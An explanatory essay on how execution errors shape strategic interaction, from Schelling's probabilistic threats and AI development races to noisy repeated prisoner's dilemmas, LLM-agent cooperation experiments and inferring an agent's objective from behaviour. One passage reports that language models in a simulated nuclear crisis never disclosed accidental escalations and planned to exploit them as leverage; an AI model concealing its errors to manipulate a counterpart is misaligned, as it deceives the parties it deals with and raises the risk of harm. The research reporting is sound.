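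The assumption of independent errors matters at least as much. Suppose both firms use copies of the same model, and a shared fault flips both actions with probability ε. Two agents that intend to cooperate then either both cooperate or both play safe, for an average of 4 − ε. An agent that plays safe against a cooperative partner gets 3 when nothing goes wrong and 0 when the fault leaves it cooperating alone, for an average of 3 − 3ε. Cooperation is now better at any error rate. Shared faults make backups less reliable, but they do much less harm than independent faults in a game where the players need to match each other.

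### Threats that rest on imperfect control

Errors can be useful to a party that wants to frighten another. A threat of mutual disaster is hard to believe, because everyone can see that the threatener would rather back down than carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) described a way to make such a threat believable, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener creates a situation that may end in disaster whether or not anyone chooses it, and that becomes safe again only when the opponent gives way.

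One of Schelling's examples is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver accelerates until a fatal crash is a real possibility and keeps going until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver never has to decide to crash. Schelling thought that a crisis between nuclear powers could work the same way, through false alarms, panic or "imperfection in the machinery of decision". He added that nobody can raise such a risk just by announcing it. The threatener has to do something that leaves both sides less sure of keeping control.

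How large must the risk be? Suppose yielding costs the opponent 10 and a disaster costs it 100. Let p₁ be the probability of disaster if it stands firm and p₀ the probability if it yields. Standing firm costs 100p₁ on average, while yielding costs 10 + 100p₀. The opponent therefore yields only if

p₁ − p₀ > 0.1.

Schelling's own formula covers the case where yielding removes the risk completely. The minimum probability is 1/(1 + X), where X is the extra loss from disaster compared with yielding, divided by what the opponent saves if it stands firm and nothing happens. Here X is 90/10 = 9, which again gives 0.1. A threatener that can control the risk should aim barely above this minimum. A higher risk adds no leverage if the opponent was going to yield anyway, and it makes disaster more likely if the threatener has misjudged the opponent or the message never arrives.

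The opponent's incentive to yield depends on how much defiance raises the risk of disaster, so accidents that happen whatever it does hurt the threatener without adding pressure. Suppose the risk is 12% if the opponent defies and zero if it yields. If an unrelated accident adds an independent 5% risk in either case, the total risks are 16.4% and 5%. The difference falls slightly, to 11.4 points, because defiance can't add to the risk when an accident has already caused the disaster. If the opponent still yields, and the threatener gains 10 when there is no disaster and loses 100 when there is, the accident risk lowers its average payoff from 10 to 4.5.

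On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm and did not pass it on. The system's error put both sides in danger and gave the Soviet Union no leverage, since the United States could not have prevented the alarm by behaving better.

The two kinds of risk often come together. Schelling compares such a threat to a watchdog that is as likely to bite innocent passers-by as it is ready to bite intruders, and he treats the accidental risk as a fixed fraction of the deliberate one. Suppose that fraction is one half and that an opponent who yields still faces the accidental risk. The opponent now yields only if defiance brings a 20% risk and yielding a 10% risk. A 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100 give the threatener an average of −1, so it should make no threat.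 Schelling's formula is more favourable to the threatener because the risk needed to make the opponent yield stays at 10%. That fits the car example, where the accidental risk has passed by the time the hitchhiker can decide whether to comply.

The two possible errors have very different effects in an automated system instructed to respond to every violation. Suppose it fails to respond to half of all violations and responds to 5% of non-violations. A response is still 45 percentage points more likely after a violation than after a non-violation, far more than the 10 points needed for deterrence. Fixing the missed responses would add little deterrence. But the false alarms reduce its owner's payoff by an average of 5 per encounter, even if the threat deters every violation.

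### Are automated nuclear threats more convincing?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find a nuclear threat more credible when a machine would carry it out. Such a machine makes no execution error if it launches as instructed. Control is still imperfect because the leader gives up the chance to change course, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window before a game of chicken. A precedent is the Soviet "Dead Hand", a partly automated system that would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and found no link to the leadership.

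In their first study, 800 British citizens read in September 2023 about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin gave NATO only a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Participants then read one of two explicit nuclear threats. In one, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically as soon as it detected a violation. Participants estimated the chance of a nuclear launch if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft, and said whether they would support NATO doing so.

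Automation raised the estimated chance of a launch by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat that left the decision to Putin. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20% with automation and 10.9% without. An explicit threat of either kind raised the share who thought a launch more likely than not to 56%, from 35% after the vague warning.

The wording probably helped, because the automated version told participants outright that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. In the second study, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version. Participants still found the automated threat more credible. The effect on their willingness to cross the line was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

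The third study used the milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament, who each read both versions. Here the pattern reversed. The MPs estimated almost the same chance of a launch for both threats (39.1% with automation and 38.5% without) but were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have expected backing down to be easier to justify.

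The surveys also asked how likely Russia was to launch by mistake if NATO did not cross the line. In the first study, automation raised this estimate by over 13 points, slightly more than it raised the estimated chance of a launch after a violation. A calculating opponent should respond to the difference between the two risks, which therefore hardly changed. Among the MPs, the difference was about 12 points without automation and 11 with it. Yet automation made both groups more reluctant to defy the threat, so this calculation cannot explain the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents may itself encourage a target to back down, but that would be rational only if backing down led Russia to switch the system off.

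All of this evidence is about first reactions to a hypothetical crisis. It suggests that a government might be tempted to automate its threats, but the advantage is small and inconsistent, and Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend that any state try it.

### Safer technology and riskier choices

If a technology's errors become rarer, its owner may use it more boldly. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can be strong enough to increase total risk.

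In an invented example, a firm can release a powerful system worth 10 or a limited one worth 4. An accident with either would cost the firm 100 and do equal damage to everyone else. The limited system has a 1% chance of an accident, so it is worth 3 on average. If the powerful system has an 8% chance, it is worth only 2, and the firm releases the limited one. Engineers then reduce the powerful system's chance of an accident to 6%. It is now worth 4, so the firm switches to it, and the risk to everyone else rises from 1% to 6%. The firm is better off, as it must be when it chooses freely and nobody else reacts, but others are worse off until the powerful system's risk falls to 1%.

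In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find the same effect in a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits may gain knowledge, and one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. The first state to deploy successfully wins. Both states receive a payoff of −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner receives 0 and the loser receives −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

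In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. When the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17% per attempt, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. An improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore move the states from the most cautious of these patterns to the least cautious. This result doesn't depend on assuming that the states coordinate badly, because Stafford and colleagues always select the equilibrium with the lowest overall risk.

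A safety improvement can raise the total risk only if it carries a state across one of these thresholds. Once both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage, any further improvement reduces the risk. There must also be a cautious option worth switching from, and for tied states Stafford and colleagues prove the result when the weaker version is quite safe and moderately effective. A modest improvement is more likely to raise the total risk between states that don't much mind losing than between bitter rivals, who will use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a possible case. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of mistakes, and a partial reduction in those mistakes might be enough to change their minds.

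*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives a rule for two firms that can each see when the other stops developing. Each firm compares the rate at which development raises its profits with the rate at which development risks a disaster that would ruin both firms. If profits grow faster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is greater, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

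Suppose another month of development raises a firm's profits by 10% at first, and that this gain falls by one percentage point each month, regardless of the rival. The firms then stop developing when the monthly gain equals the monthly risk of disaster.

| Monthly risk of disaster | Firms stop after | Total probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 months | 15% |
| 5% | 5 months | 22% |
| 2% | 8 months | 15% |

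Reducing the monthly risk from 8% to 5% makes disaster more likely, and only a further reduction to 2% returns the total risk to its original level. Stafford and colleagues found the same hump-shaped pattern, which suggests that small safety improvements to a very dangerous technology deserve more suspicion than improvements to one that firms already use freely.

The rule for stopping also resembles the stag hunt, because a firm that wants to stop only if its rival stops has to judge how reliable the rival is. *Racing to Ruin* allows for a type of rival that never stops. If each firm considers such a rival too likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms would have stopped.

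### When faster safety research slows the race

Their second paper complicates the argument. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed while safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes once a firm is ahead of safety) and on two cutoffs:

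(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium below the lower cutoff, and only permanent pacing is an equilibrium above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

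With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If a technical fix lowers the hazard from 0.6 to 0.45, permanent pacing stops being an equilibrium because of risk compensation. If safety research speeds up instead, raising g to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a hazard of 0.45 pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A racing firm gains only the difference between its own speed and the speed of safety progress, which shrinks as that progress speeds up. Safety work therefore favours racing when it makes running ahead of safety less dangerous, and pacing when it lets firms move faster without running ahead.

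Safety work that reduces risk may still leave most of the race between laboratories in place. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Gan takes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers that probability to 53.6%, while a common limit on the share used for capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The safety requirement reduces the risk much less because each laboratory still wants to arrive first.

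### What people did in an experimental race

These models assume that players weigh the risk and respond to it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback. Its probability rose with the share of their choices that had been Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

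Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. They found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. If people behaved like the players in these models, a fall from 90% to 60% could have tempted some of them into more Unsafe play. In the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the models harms both sides. This probably doesn't explain why the groups behaved alike, because Stafford and colleagues get the same risk compensation when the harm is private.

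The state of the race did predict Unsafe choices. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, when players were level and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8. People who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe more often later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. They fit another result from Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a state that is behind takes the greatest risks when it strongly dislikes losing and its weaker technology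 still has a fair chance of winning. In that situation, the overall risk falls if the state catches up.

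## Working out how errors change repeated dealings

When the same parties meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time, so a single slip can affect many later rounds. Game theorists usually study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms' agents exchange sales forecasts every week. An agent cooperates by sending its forecast and defects by withholding it.

| | Second agent sends | Second agent withholds |
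|---|---|---|
| **First agent sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so if they deal with each other for only one week, both should withhold, although both would be better off if they both shared. Repetition can change this, because an agent that withholds this week may get nothing next week. An execution error here is an upload that fails after the agent has decided to send a file, or a scheduled job that sends a file the agent meant to withhold.

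### How one slip becomes a feud

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for this game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, which had no execution errors.

If both agents play tit-for-tat and the first agent's upload fails in week 2, the following happens.

| Week | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
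|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends | sends | 3, 3 |
| 2 | withholds (slip) | sends | 5, 0 |
| 3 | sends | withholds | 0, 5 |
| 4 | withholds | sends | 5, 0 |

The agents now take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Only another slip can end the pattern. If the agent whose turn it is to withhold sends its file by accident, both agents return to cooperation. If the agent whose turn it is to send fails to do so, both withhold from then on, and each gets 1 until another slip restarts the alternating punishment.

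With rare errors, a slip during a feud is equally likely to lead to cooperation or to mutual defection, and a slip in either of those leads back to a feud. All three conditions last equally long on average. The agents therefore spend half their time feuding, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting:

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes err earn the same as two players who toss coins. This result doesn't depend on the error rate, which is why *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. The error rate does determine how fast payoffs decline. If each agent errs 1% of the time, the expected payoff is 2.90 in round 10, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.27 in round 200. The long-run payoff is therefore far too low an estimate for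 a relationship of ten rounds.

### Three ways to end the feud

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity. A generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, with probability q. How large can q be before the other player takes advantage? A player that defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If it then cooperates again, it loses 3 points in the next round whenever the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

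2 ≤ 3(1 − q),

so q can be at most 1/3. That limit assumes that the next round is certain to happen. If there is a 10% chance that the relationship ends after each round, the next round's punishment counts for less, and q must stay below about 26%.

The feud ends at the first act of forgiveness. With q at 1/3, it lasts three rounds on average, counting the round of the slip.

Contrition, which Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund analysed in 1997, instead has the player that erred accept its punishment. Each player has a standing, good or bad. A player loses its good standing if it defects when it should have cooperated, and regains it by cooperating once. A contrite player defects only if its own standing is good and the other's is bad. After a failed upload, the first agent therefore sends its next forecast while the second withholds. The second agent's defection was justified, so it keeps its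 good standing, and both cooperate in the following round. Over the round with the failed upload and the round with the punishment, each agent earns a total of 5 instead of 6.

A player using win-stay lose-shift keeps no record of standing. It repeats its last action if that action earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If both players use this rule and one withholds by accident, that player earns 5 and withholds again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to withholding. Both then earn 1, so both switch and cooperation resumes.

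The first two columns of the table give each strategy's long-run payoff per round against a copy of itself. The last two show what happens when it plays, without errors, against a player that always defects.

| Strategy | 1% errors | 10% errors | Own payoff against a constant defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
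| Contrite | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.5 | 3 |

Contrition only works for execution errors that the erring player knows about, although it looks best on every other count. Suppose the second agent's mail filter deletes a forecast that the first agent sent. The second agent thinks the first has lost its good standing, so it withholds its own forecast. The first agent sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it. The two soon take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do after an error. The same happens if the first agent's upload fails without an error message, because that agent believes it cooperated. A firm that wants a contrite agent must therefore make sure the agent checks what it actually executed.

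Generosity and win-stay lose-shift recover from both kinds of error because neither requires the players to agree on who was at fault, but both lose points to an exploiter. Molander's claim that generosity carries no risk of exploitation is right in the sense that a defector would earn more by cooperating (3 points per round instead of 2.33). But if the other player defects anyway, the generous player earns a third of a point less per round than tit-for-tat would.

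Win-stay lose-shift is more exposed to deliberate defection. At these payoffs, a player that defects against it for two rounds gets 5 + 1, the same total as from two rounds of mutual cooperation. If future rounds are at all uncertain, defecting is better than cooperating.

Experiments with people also favour generosity. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that unintended errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and recommends responding more generously than tit-for-tat does. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, by Klapwijk and Van Lange, argues that generosity helps because it communicates trust. An automated counterpart may not interpret generosity as trust, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on trust.

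### Judging whether a defection was intended

Generous players forgive at random. A player that knows the error rate can instead estimate how likely it is that a particular defection was a slip. Let p be the probability, before the observation, that the partner intended to cooperate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it intended to cooperate even though it was seen to defect:

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

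Suppose the prior probability that a partner intends to cooperate is 90%, and errors reverse 5% of its actions. In 1,000 rounds, the partner would intend to cooperate in 900 and defect by mistake in 45 of those. It would intend to defect in the other 100 and do so in 95. Since 45 of the 140 defections are mistakes, observing a defection lowers the probability that the partner intended to cooperate from 90% to about 32%.

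A defection is less likely to be a slip when the partner is more reliable. If the prior probability of good intent is 90%, a defection lowers it to 8% at an error rate of 1%, and to 50% at an error rate of 10%. In general, a defection is more likely than not to be a slip only if p > 1 − ε, where p is the prior and ε is the error rate. For a partner with a 5% error rate, the prior must therefore be above 95%.

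Later rounds can quickly reveal the partner's intention if it stays the same. At a 5% error rate, the probability that the partner intends to cooperate falls from 32% to about 2% after a second defection, but returns to 90% if the partner cooperates instead.

An agent can be better off forgiving a harmful move even when it probably wasn't a slip. Suppose that retaliating against a well-meaning partner starts a ten-round feud in which the agent loses 5 points in total, while forgiving a hostile partner once loses it 1 point. If there is a 32% chance that the partner meant well, the agent's expected loss is 1.6 points if it retaliates and 0.7 if it forgives. It should therefore forgive once and watch what happens next.

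### When both sides infer intent

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that reasons this way. It treats its partner's intention as hidden and the executed action as a noisy sign of it. As it plays, it learns how its partner tends to respond, and it chooses actions partly for their payoff and partly for what they will reveal. A comparison agent uses the same method but assumes that every executed action was intended. Mahadew and Shock tested both agents in runs of 5,000 rounds, with error rates from 0 to 25% and the payoffs above.

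Their forgiveness condition extends the rule p > 1 − ε to several rounds. The agent looks at h rounds and asks whether its partner meant to cooperate in all of them or to defect. The largest number of defections it should still blame on noise is

k* = ½ × (h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)), rounded down.

Here pʰ is the probability that the partner's good intent lasts for all h rounds. With five rounds, an error rate of 5% and a learned p of 95.4%, pʰ is 79%, and the agent should forgive up to two defections.

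Inferring intent helped only slightly against a partner that plays tit-for-tat. Mahadew and Shock describe a consistent advantage, but in the shorter runs they used to choose each agent's settings, the selected versions of the two agents scored 2.78 and 2.77 at 5% noise, and both scored 2.57 at 10%. Part of any advantage may also come from the inferring agent knowing the true error rate, which the comparison agent did not know.

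When two inferring agents met, cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15% noise.

| Error rate | Chance that good intent lasts five rounds | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 61% | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 26% | 25% | 72% |

The last column shows how often both actions would come out as cooperation if both agents always intended it. The agents could still forgive two defections in five at every error rate in the table, so they had not lost the ability to recognise slips. Their partner's actual behaviour had changed. Once noise has pushed one agent into retaliating, its defections are intentional. The other agent correctly infers hostility and retaliates too. These accurate inferences keep the feud going, and both agents learn that cooperation doesn't last.

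The 10–15% threshold is specific to these agents, which started with no expectations about their partner, and is not a property of noise in general. When the agents started out expecting reciprocity, mutual cooperation at 15% noise was 71%. That is almost the maximum possible at that noise level, so they must almost never have intended to defect. It is unknown whether such a trusting pair could defend itself against an exploiter, because these starting beliefs were tested only between copies of the same agent.

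Cooperation also depended on how often the agents updated their beliefs about their partner. In the shorter runs at 5% noise, agents that updated every 50 rounds cooperated in 82% of rounds, while those that updated every five rounds cooperated in 16%.

Generous tit-for-tat is a useful benchmark. Two players using it would average 2.86, 2.74 and 2.64 points at error rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The inferring agents without starting expectations scored 2.84, 2.69 and 2.11 at the same rates. They had to learn about their partner from scratch, which a fixed rule doesn't have to do, but the comparison suggests that a designer should have a good reason before replacing simple forgiveness with elaborate inference.

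Agents that infer intent can also learn to exploit others. Against win-stay lose-shift, both the inferring agent and the comparison agent learned to earn alternating payoffs of 5 points and 1 point, through the free defection described earlier. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperative partner, inference made little difference and cooperation did not collapse suddenly.

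### Strategies written by language models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They turned the strategies into computer programs and ran matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each action had a 10% chance of flipping from cooperation to defection or the reverse.

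The cooperative strategies earned almost 3 points a round against each other without noise. With noise, GPT-4o's earned 2.62 and Claude's 2.07. At this error rate, generous tit-for-tat earns 2.74 in the long run and plain tit-for-tat earns 2.25. GPT-4o's strategies came fairly close to generous tit-for-tat, a good simple rule, while Claude's did worse than plain tit-for-tat, whose weakness Molander had described forty years earlier.

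The wording of the request made a large difference. When Willis and colleagues first described the game as an everyday situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.51 under noise. So the model may have had the idea of an accident but, in the low-scoring case, not applied it because the request was phrased as abstract game theory.

Willis and colleagues also let successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones in small populations. Starting from equal numbers of each type, noise made it more likely that only aggressive strategies would survive. Noise raised the share of such outcomes from 16% to 37% for Claude when the prompt asked it to criticise and revise its strategy. They suggest that noise masks aggression, because a victim can't be sure that a defection was intended.

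Noise may only have reduced the penalty for aggression, which would also fit the numbers. If all three types were equally successful, each would take over in about a third of cases by chance. Aggressive strategies still earned less than the others under noise, but the gap was often smaller.

### How a longer memory can prolong a feud

A language-model agent usually sees a record of past rounds in its prompt, so a slip can remain there for many rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of this record from 0 to 80 rounds for seven models in four games, each lasting up to 500 rounds. Cooperation declined with longer records in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations.

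The prisoner's dilemma was the exception. Five of the seven models cooperated in almost every round when they could see at least one past round, but in only 3–54% of rounds when they could see none. The other two cooperated less when they could see more of the past. As the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92% to 21% and Mistral-7B's fell from 97% to 85%.

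The content of the record mattered more than its length. In a trust game, Liu and colleagues still showed agents 80 rounds of history but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. They also paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80, and the agents that saw 80 cooperated less.

They propose that an occasional noisy action triggers retaliation, which then fills the record and makes further retaliation more likely. This is plausible and resembles what happened to the inferring agents that revised their beliefs too often. But the researchers don't describe injecting any errors. The first defections came from the models themselves and may have been deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat a known slip. Deleting old defections from the record would also make an agent easier to exploit,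 unless it keeps track of partners that defect persistently.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) injected errors into 21 games in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more extreme, the simulation sometimes replaced its choice with an action one to three steps more extreme. The probability was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that the change was an accident.

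Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. They produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other.

The models tended to interpret their rivals' accidents as deliberate. After an accident on Claude's side, for example, GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent had a consistent bias towards escalation. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to attribute others' actions to their character rather than their circumstances. He supports the finding with quotations but doesn't count how often it happened.

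The models may not have been reasoning badly. Claude's actions at the middle and upper levels were more extreme than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Suppose a rival does this on purpose 60% of the time, and accidents affect 10% of its other turns. Then about 94% of the actions that exceed its announcements are deliberate, and a model that always assumes they are deliberate will rarely be wrong. The assumption is harder to justify when the rival is GPT-5.2, which went well beyond its announcements in only about 10% of turns.

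The simulation also pushed the models towards suspicion. One side's briefing described the opposing leader as erratic, and each model saw a list of its opponent's worst departures from announced actions, under a heading that called them deceptions. An accident large enough to enter that list was therefore mislabelled as a deception. A firm that gives its agent a summary of a partner's past conduct could make the same mistake by recording a late delivery as a "breach" before anyone knows why it was late. An outside analyst would need tests as well as a record of play to establish the cause.

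### Admitting an error and making it good

The prompts in Payne's simulation invited models to consider telling their opponent about an accident, but none did. Several instead planned to use the ambiguity. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that its accident might give it leverage by making the opponent believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

This doesn't show that language models would hide an error from a trading partner. In the simulation, one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the two sides had little to gain jointly from honesty. In the forecast exchange, a feud costs both firms money, so the agent that made the error has a reason to explain it.

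An agent's admission that it defected by accident should raise its partner's trust only if a hostile agent would be less likely to make the same claim. In the earlier case, one defection leaves a 32% chance that the agent has good intent. If well-meaning agents always report their slips and hostile agents claim an accident every time they defect, the report leaves that chance unchanged. The chance rises to 49% if hostile agents make the claim half the time, and to 83% if they make it one time in ten. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a server log of the failed upload, helps because it makes false claims rarer.

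Compensation can serve the same purpose without any proof. When the first agent's upload fails, it gains 2 points and its partner loses 3. Suppose the first agent then gives its partner 3 points and both go on cooperating.

| Total over two rounds | Agent that slipped | Partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Slip, then payment of 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Slip, then contrition | 5 | 5 | 10 |

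The payment leaves the partner no worse off than if nothing had gone wrong, and it leaves the agent that slipped at least as well off as contrition would. It also removes the incentive to fake accidents, since a deliberate defection followed by the payment brings 2 points instead of 3. The partner doesn't need to work out whether the defection was intended. Contrition remains useful where the agents can't pay each other or aren't authorized to.

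One small test has examined how a language model responds to such amends. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents based on Gemini Pro chose how much to produce in a shared market, where each unit lowers the price for both. Without exchanging messages, the agents moved within five rounds from 5 units each, the Nash equilibrium, to 3.75 each, which maximises their joint profit. The researchers then made one agent produce 5.625 units, which would earn it the most if the other stayed at 3.75. The other agent raised its output to 5. When the researchers next cut the first agent's output to 2.5, the other agent went back to 3.75.

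Yao and colleagues call this cut an apology, but it contained no words. It did sacrifice profit, since against a rival that produces 5 units, an output of 2.5 earns 18.75, while 3.75 earns about 23.4. The test therefore supports compensating a rival more than admitting a mistake, and it doesn't show whether an explanation alone would have restored cooperation.

Even that support is weak, because the researchers show only one such run. The cooperative prompt they print for their other game tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it. If the agents in this market had similar instructions, they were partly carrying out the researchers' strategy when they retaliated and forgave.

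## Testing whether a failure came from execution or from the objective

Suppose a purchasing agent receives two quotes for the same part and always picks the more expensive one. It may want a low price but have a fault that reverses every comparison. It may want a high price and choose without error. Or it may have no preference about price and follow the rule "take the more expensive quote". The firm needs to know which explanation is right, because it would repair the software if comparisons were reversed and change the objective if the agent wanted high prices. But all three explanations predict the same choice for every pair of quotes, so the firm can't tell them apart by watching the agent for longer.

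### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything between the objective and the executed action, including false beliefs, bad choices and execution errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

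For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this. More data can't weaken the result, because it already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. If an assistant serves someone whose objective it can't identify, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some objective that fits the evidence.

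A preference for simple explanations can't separate an agent that seeks high prices well from one that seeks low prices but has a fault that reverses every comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, which sets a minimum length. The rule "take the higher quote", with no objective attached, is almost that short, and so is the objective "do whatever this agent does", pursued perfectly. Turning the low-price explanation into the high-price one means reversing both the objective and the planner, which makes the program barely longer because it only adds two minus signs.

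Armstrong and Mindermann also think the explanation a sensible person would give is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it, and the point about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

### Assumptions that break the tie

An analyst can get further only by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which can't be inferred from observation. People make these assumptions about each other all the time.

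The usual assumption is that an agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, as in the logit formula. This rules out an agent that wants the cheaper quote but compares prices backwards, so an agent that always picks the more expensive quote must want it. However, under this assumption, systematic mistakes can be misread as preferences. For instance, a steering fault that always pulls a car to the left would look like a preference for going left.

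An analyst can instead assume that the objective stays the same while something else changes, such as the agent's information or the form it fills in. Most of the tests below rely on this assumption. They change one step between the agent's objective and the outcome, then check whether the failure changes too.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he is ahead. These objectives are opposites, but either one explains the call. If Alice were a program, an analyst could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. This would reveal the program's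 objective only if its variables mean what their names suggest.

### Repeating the same situation

The easiest test is to restore the situation just before the failure, with the same instructions and the same messages from the other party, and run the agent repeatedly. If it fails nearly every time, the cause is systematic, which means a wrong objective, a false belief or a consistent fault. If it fails only occasionally, there is noise in its reasoning or execution.

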